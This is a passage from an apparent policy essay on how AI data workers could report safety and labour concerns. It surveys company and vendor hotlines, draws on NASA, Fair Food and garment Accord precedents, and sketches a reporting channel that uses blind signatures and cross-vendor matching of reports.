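| Anthropic | 10 | 0 |
| Google | 10 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 10 |
| Meta | 2 | 8 |
| xAI | 2 | 0 |

Anthropic's and Google's whistleblowing policies cover the most people, but the companies do little to let those people read them. In the survey behind the scores, the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), both companies said they protect suppliers and vendors "with access to company systems". A rater who logs in only to a vendor's platform may not have that access. Anthropic later published a policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its commitments on catastrophic risks. But AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, notes that Anthropic wrote the reporting policy for employees and board members.

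OpenAI has broadened its policy since it got that score. The version that OpenAI (2026) released in January covers its "extended workforce" and anyone else who provides services to the company, which should include vendors' raters. They can report anonymously through its Integrity Line. In a footnote, OpenAI tells the extended workforce to go to their own employer first, unless the matter is an emergency or involves OpenAI's employees. But this footnote is in the section on misconduct, and the section on AI safety concerns has no such instruction. One of the safety section's examples, a model whose unsafe or misleading output could cause harm, fits the dosage guidelines well.

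OpenAI's supplier code, last updated in October 2026, requires vendors to open reporting channels to subcontracted and platform workers. Vendors may not discourage anyone from reporting directly to OpenAI or to a government authority, so an NDA that forbids such reports would violate the code. The code also bans unpaid work and an "excessive work pace". These terms are strong, but OpenAI decides whether to enforce them, and a worker probably couldn't sue over a violation.

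A report about a deliberate decision might also change nothing. When someone raises a safety concern, OpenAI's compliance staff check whether the right people made the decision with enough information, and the policy states that this isn't a formal investigation. If those people had approved the looser dosage rules, the staff could close the case without anyone outside OpenAI hearing about it. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company's, but notes that it offers no way to appeal.

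Google and Meta have offered their own hotlines to vendors' workers for years. Google (2019) said its extended workforce could use the same helpline as employees, anonymously if they chose. Gale and Chandra (2019), in *An Update on Compensating and Supporting Facebook's Contractors*, said that anyone who did contract work at Facebook, including content reviewers, could report directly to the company. Meta's code of conduct still lists an anonymous line. But under Meta's harassment policy, contingent workers should report concerns to their own employer, so a moderator who reads both may not know which to follow.

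Outsiders can't tell whether data workers use any of these reporting lines. All eight companies scored zero for measuring how well their reporting systems work, and AIWI's *AI Companies* finds that none of six developers publishes outcomes.

### Vendors' hotlines

Some vendors run hotlines too. Appen reports that its whistleblower policy covers crowd contractors as well as employees, and that both can report anonymously through a third party. Appen's *Group Whistleblower / Speak Up Policy* applies worldwide, but states that it isn't part of any employment contract, which would make it hard for a worker to sue Appen for ignoring it. TP (formerly Teleperformance) also has a hotline, described in its *Global Ethics Hotline Policy* (2025). Google's supplier code requires vendors to let workers report grievances anonymously and to forbid retaliation.

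These hotlines suit complaints about a manager or a missing payment, which the vendor can fix, better than complaints about a client's guidelines.

### Psst, AIWI and similar groups

Psst, a nonprofit that helps tech and government workers in the United States and Britain, comes closest to what a rater needs. AIWI says the nonprofit's encrypted "Psst Safe" matches similar reports so that people can blow the whistle together and anonymously. This could help raters a lot, because each sees only a small part of a project.

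AIWI's Third Opinion service helps people who aren't sure that what they have seen is a problem. They submit a question without confidential details, and independent experts answer it through an encrypted tool. A rater could ask whether dosage advice without warnings is dangerous without mentioning the client. However, AIWI describes its mission as supporting "frontier AI employees". Most of the tech whistleblowers named in its directory of support groups, such as Frances Haugen of Facebook, had worked for the company they exposed.

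These groups are also small. According to AIWI, The Signals Network, which helps whistleblowers work with the media, had about 40 cases in a year, a third of them in tech. The workers laid off at Sama alone could have made more requests than that.

### Pilots' reports to NASA

Other industries have run reporting systems for decades. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, D.C., after its crew misunderstood an instruction, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

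The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, then set up a reporting programme, but pilots were wary of confessing errors to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976, they have sent their reports to NASA, which can't punish them. People who report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System give their names so that analysts can call them with questions. NASA then removes the names and sends back the identifying part of the form as a receipt.

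The receipt is valuable because the FAA won't fine or suspend someone who reports a violation within ten days, as long as the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and was the person's first in five years. The FAA can still record that the violation happened.

In recent years NASA has received roughly 100,000 reports a year, and it says it has never revealed who sent one. Its analysts look for patterns and send alerts to the FAA and the industry. Nobody knows how many accidents this has prevented, because aviation adopted many other safety measures during the same decades. NASA warns that the number of reports about a problem doesn't measure how common it is.

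A channel for data workers could remove names and pool reports for analysis, as the aviation system does, but it would be much harder to offer immunity. The FAA can offer pilots immunity because it issues the licences they are afraid of losing. Raters are afraid of losing work, and only the vendor or the client can promise not to take it away.

### Tomato pickers and their buyers

The Fair Food Program uses contracts with buyers to address workers' fear of losing work. The Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a farmworkers' group, extended it to most of Florida's tomato farms in 2011. Buyers such as McDonald's and Walmart sign binding agreements to pay a small premium that goes to the pickers and to stop buying from any grower the programme suspends. Workers can call a hotline at any hour. A separate body, the Fair Food Standards Council, investigates their complaints and audits the farms.

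By the programme's own figures, the council has handled thousands of complaints and resolves most of them within a month, though a quick resolution isn't always a fair one. Still, growers have a reason to cooperate, because they would lose their largest customers if they were suspended.

AI companies have similar power over their vendors, some of which get nearly half of their revenue from one client. Binding agreements between clients and a workers' group could therefore work for complaints about unpaid training or poor counselling. They would work badly for complaints about the dosage guidelines, because the client that would have to enforce the agreement also wrote the guidelines. By contrast, McDonald's can punish a grower when a picker reports a violent supervisor, because McDonald's had no part in the violence.

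Buyers also had to be pressured into joining. Taco Bell's parent company signed the first agreement in 2005, after a four-year consumer boycott. AI companies haven't faced a comparable campaign over data work, and several won't name their vendors.

### Garment factories after Rana Plaza

The International Accord, which covers safety in garment factories, puts more obligations on buyers. Clothing brands and unions signed its first version in May 2013, weeks after the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Engineers inspected about 1,600 factories and published their findings for each one. Brands had to make sure factories could afford the repairs, and had to stop buying from those that refused to make them. Workers could report dangers directly to the Accord.

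When the first version expired in 2018, factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards found in the initial inspections. This result is more concrete than any from the other two programmes, because an engineer can return and check whether a fire door opens. The unions could also take brands to binding arbitration, which they did twice in 2016, and one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million.

Data work lacks several things that the Accord relied on. A factory stays in one place for years, while a rating project may end in weeks. Inspectors can check a building for cracks without a brand's permission, but only the client can show how its guidelines affected a model. The deaths at Rana Plaza also put public pressure on every brand at once, and nothing like that has happened in data work. Even so, a client could already sign a contract with a similar arbitration clause.

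### A possible channel for data workers

The design below combines these models with the existing channels. Nobody appears to have built all of it for data workers, but most of the steps have some precedent. The proposals in the table come from Keri Lloyd, a human rights adviser quoted by Runyon (2025) in *Human Layer of AI*.

| Step | Tried or proposed? |
|---|---|
| 1. Intake in workers' languages | Fair Food runs a hotline for migrant workers, and Lloyd proposes multilingual help for platform workers |
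| 2. Proof of employment without exposing identity | NASA removes names after intake, but the stricter version described below is new here |
| 3. Removal of user data | AI companies filter chats before review, with errors |
| 4. Sorting by type of claim | Hotlines do this routinely |
| 5. Matching across vendors | Psst matches reports, though not specifically for data vendors |
| 6. Inquiry to the client | Lloyd proposes that vendors and clients handle complaints jointly |
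| 7. Publication of totals | NASA and the Accord publish findings, but AI companies don't |
| 8. Feedback to the worker | The EU tool has an anonymous inbox |

Suppose a rater at a Nairobi vendor reports a change to the dosage guidelines. They contact the channel from their own phone, in Swahili or English. Someone from a workers' association asks which rule changed, when, and whether the rater saw both versions. Any guesses about the client's motive go in a separate field.

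A verifier at the association then has to confirm that the rater has the job, because a rival vendor or AI company might send in false reports. The verifier looks at a payslip or work dashboard, keeps no copy, and approves a one-time code. The verifier, who knows the rater's name, never sees the report, and the analysts receive it with only the code.

The verifier and an analyst could still identify the rater by comparing their records. A blind signature, a cryptographic method from the 1980s, prevents this. The rater's phone creates a random code and disguises it with a second random number. The verifier signs the disguised code, and the phone removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on a code the verifier has never seen. A blind signature hides the rater only among the other people the association verifies, so the association should verify many at once, including some who have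 nothing to report.

A rival could still bribe a real worker to lie. But each worker gets only one code per project, so one person can't pose as several, and the people running the channel wouldn't treat a single report as proof.

Next, the channel's staff remove user data. The rater shouldn't send any chats. Guidelines usually contain few chats, but some of their examples may come from real users. Staff should also retype the relevant passages instead of forwarding the file, since a vendor can trace a leak by giving each worker a slightly different copy.

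In this case, the channel needs only the two sentences that changed and their dates, not the whole manual. This limits the exposure of trade secrets, which companies will raise as an objection. The client already has those sentences, so asking about them reveals nothing new to it. Theft of the channel's data is a more serious risk, as the Mercor breach showed, so whoever runs the channel should delete data they no longer need.

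Most reports will probably be about pay. If 900 out of 1,000 reports in a year were pay complaints and each took 15 minutes to sort, sorting them would take 225 hours, or about six weeks of one person's time. The channel could manage that, but it could not resolve all 900. It should pass them, with the worker's consent, to unions, labour inspectors or the vendor's own hotline, and keep a record of any that involve deadlines, because deadlines can affect the quality of ratings. It should send privacy reports to a data protection authority and the dosage report to an analyst who knows about model training.

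When a rater at a Nairobi vendor reports a rule change, the analyst checks it against reports from other vendors. If a rater at a Manila vendor has reported the same change in the same week, the client probably ordered it. If raters in Manila still have the old rule, the Nairobi vendor may have written the new one itself, or the client may be testing it at one site. Code names differ between vendors, so the analyst has to compare wording and dates. The analyst should also check that the two raters haven't read the same forum post.

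Matching works much better on big projects. Suppose each rater has a 1% chance of reporting a bad rule, and they decide independently. On a project with 300 raters, the chance of at least two reports is about 80%. With 30 raters, it's about 4%. The channel therefore can't require a match in every case, and should act on a single report if it includes a convincing document and the danger is serious. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes whistleblower programmes as a simple, ready-to-use way to check compliance with AI treaties, but says their effectiveness depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are.

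Once the analyst has a match, the channel's staff write to the client, quoting both versions of the rule and asking whether the client made the change, why, and whether it tested the effect on the model. They set a deadline of 30 days, in line with OpenAI's own policy of giving people who report misconduct an update within that time. If the client confirms the change and says that a later filter adds the missing warnings, the staff can't inspect the filter, but they can ask independent testers to put dosage questions to the chatbot. If the client doesn't answer, they can forward the report to a regulator with the power to demand documents.

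The client might respond by dropping the vendor. The channel can make this less likely by not naming the vendor and by waiting for reports from two vendors, but neither precaution helps if the client gave the rule to only one vendor. Real protection would have to come from the client's contracts. The first Accord required brands to keep their orders from the main factories at about the previous level for two years, as long as the business was viable and the factories met the safety terms. An AI client could promise not to end a contract because of a report, and to give several months' notice if it leaves for another reason. Lloyd recommends notice and transition support for workers when a client leaves. OpenAI's supplier code protects workers who report but contains no promise to keep buying from their vendor.

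Every three months, the channel would publish the number of reports by subject and outcome, and the number of inquiries each client had answered. It should leave out very small groups, because "one report from Nairobi about medical guidelines" could identify the rater. It would also have to repeat NASA's warning about reading too much into the totals.

Finally, the rater uses their code to read the result in an inbox that doesn't depend on their vendor account. They learn that a second vendor's raters had the same rule, what the client answered, and what the testers found. A month or so later, the channel asks whether they have lost any work. It can't get the work back, but it can refer them to a lawyer while they still have their records.

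Whoever funds a reporting channel could end up controlling it. AI companies might prefer one that handles pay disputes and ignores guidelines, while donors who worry about catastrophic risk might want the opposite. The Accord charged brands according to how much they bought and gave unions half the seats on its steering committee. A channel for data work could charge clients by a similar formula, fixed for several years so that no company could cut its payment after an awkward inquiry.

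Control of a reporting channel can shift after it is set up. In 2020, the Accord's work in Bangladesh passed to a new council that gave factory owners seats alongside brands and unions, and labour groups worried about the council's independence. A channel for data workers should therefore need the consent of the workers' representatives before changing how it investigates.

The first five steps don't need any client's permission. A workers' association and a group like Psst could try them on one large project for a few months, at modest cost, and count how many reports matched. The inquiry to the client is harder to test, because a client can ignore a letter from a nonprofit. Testing it would require a regulator to take part or at least one AI company to agree in advance to answer.
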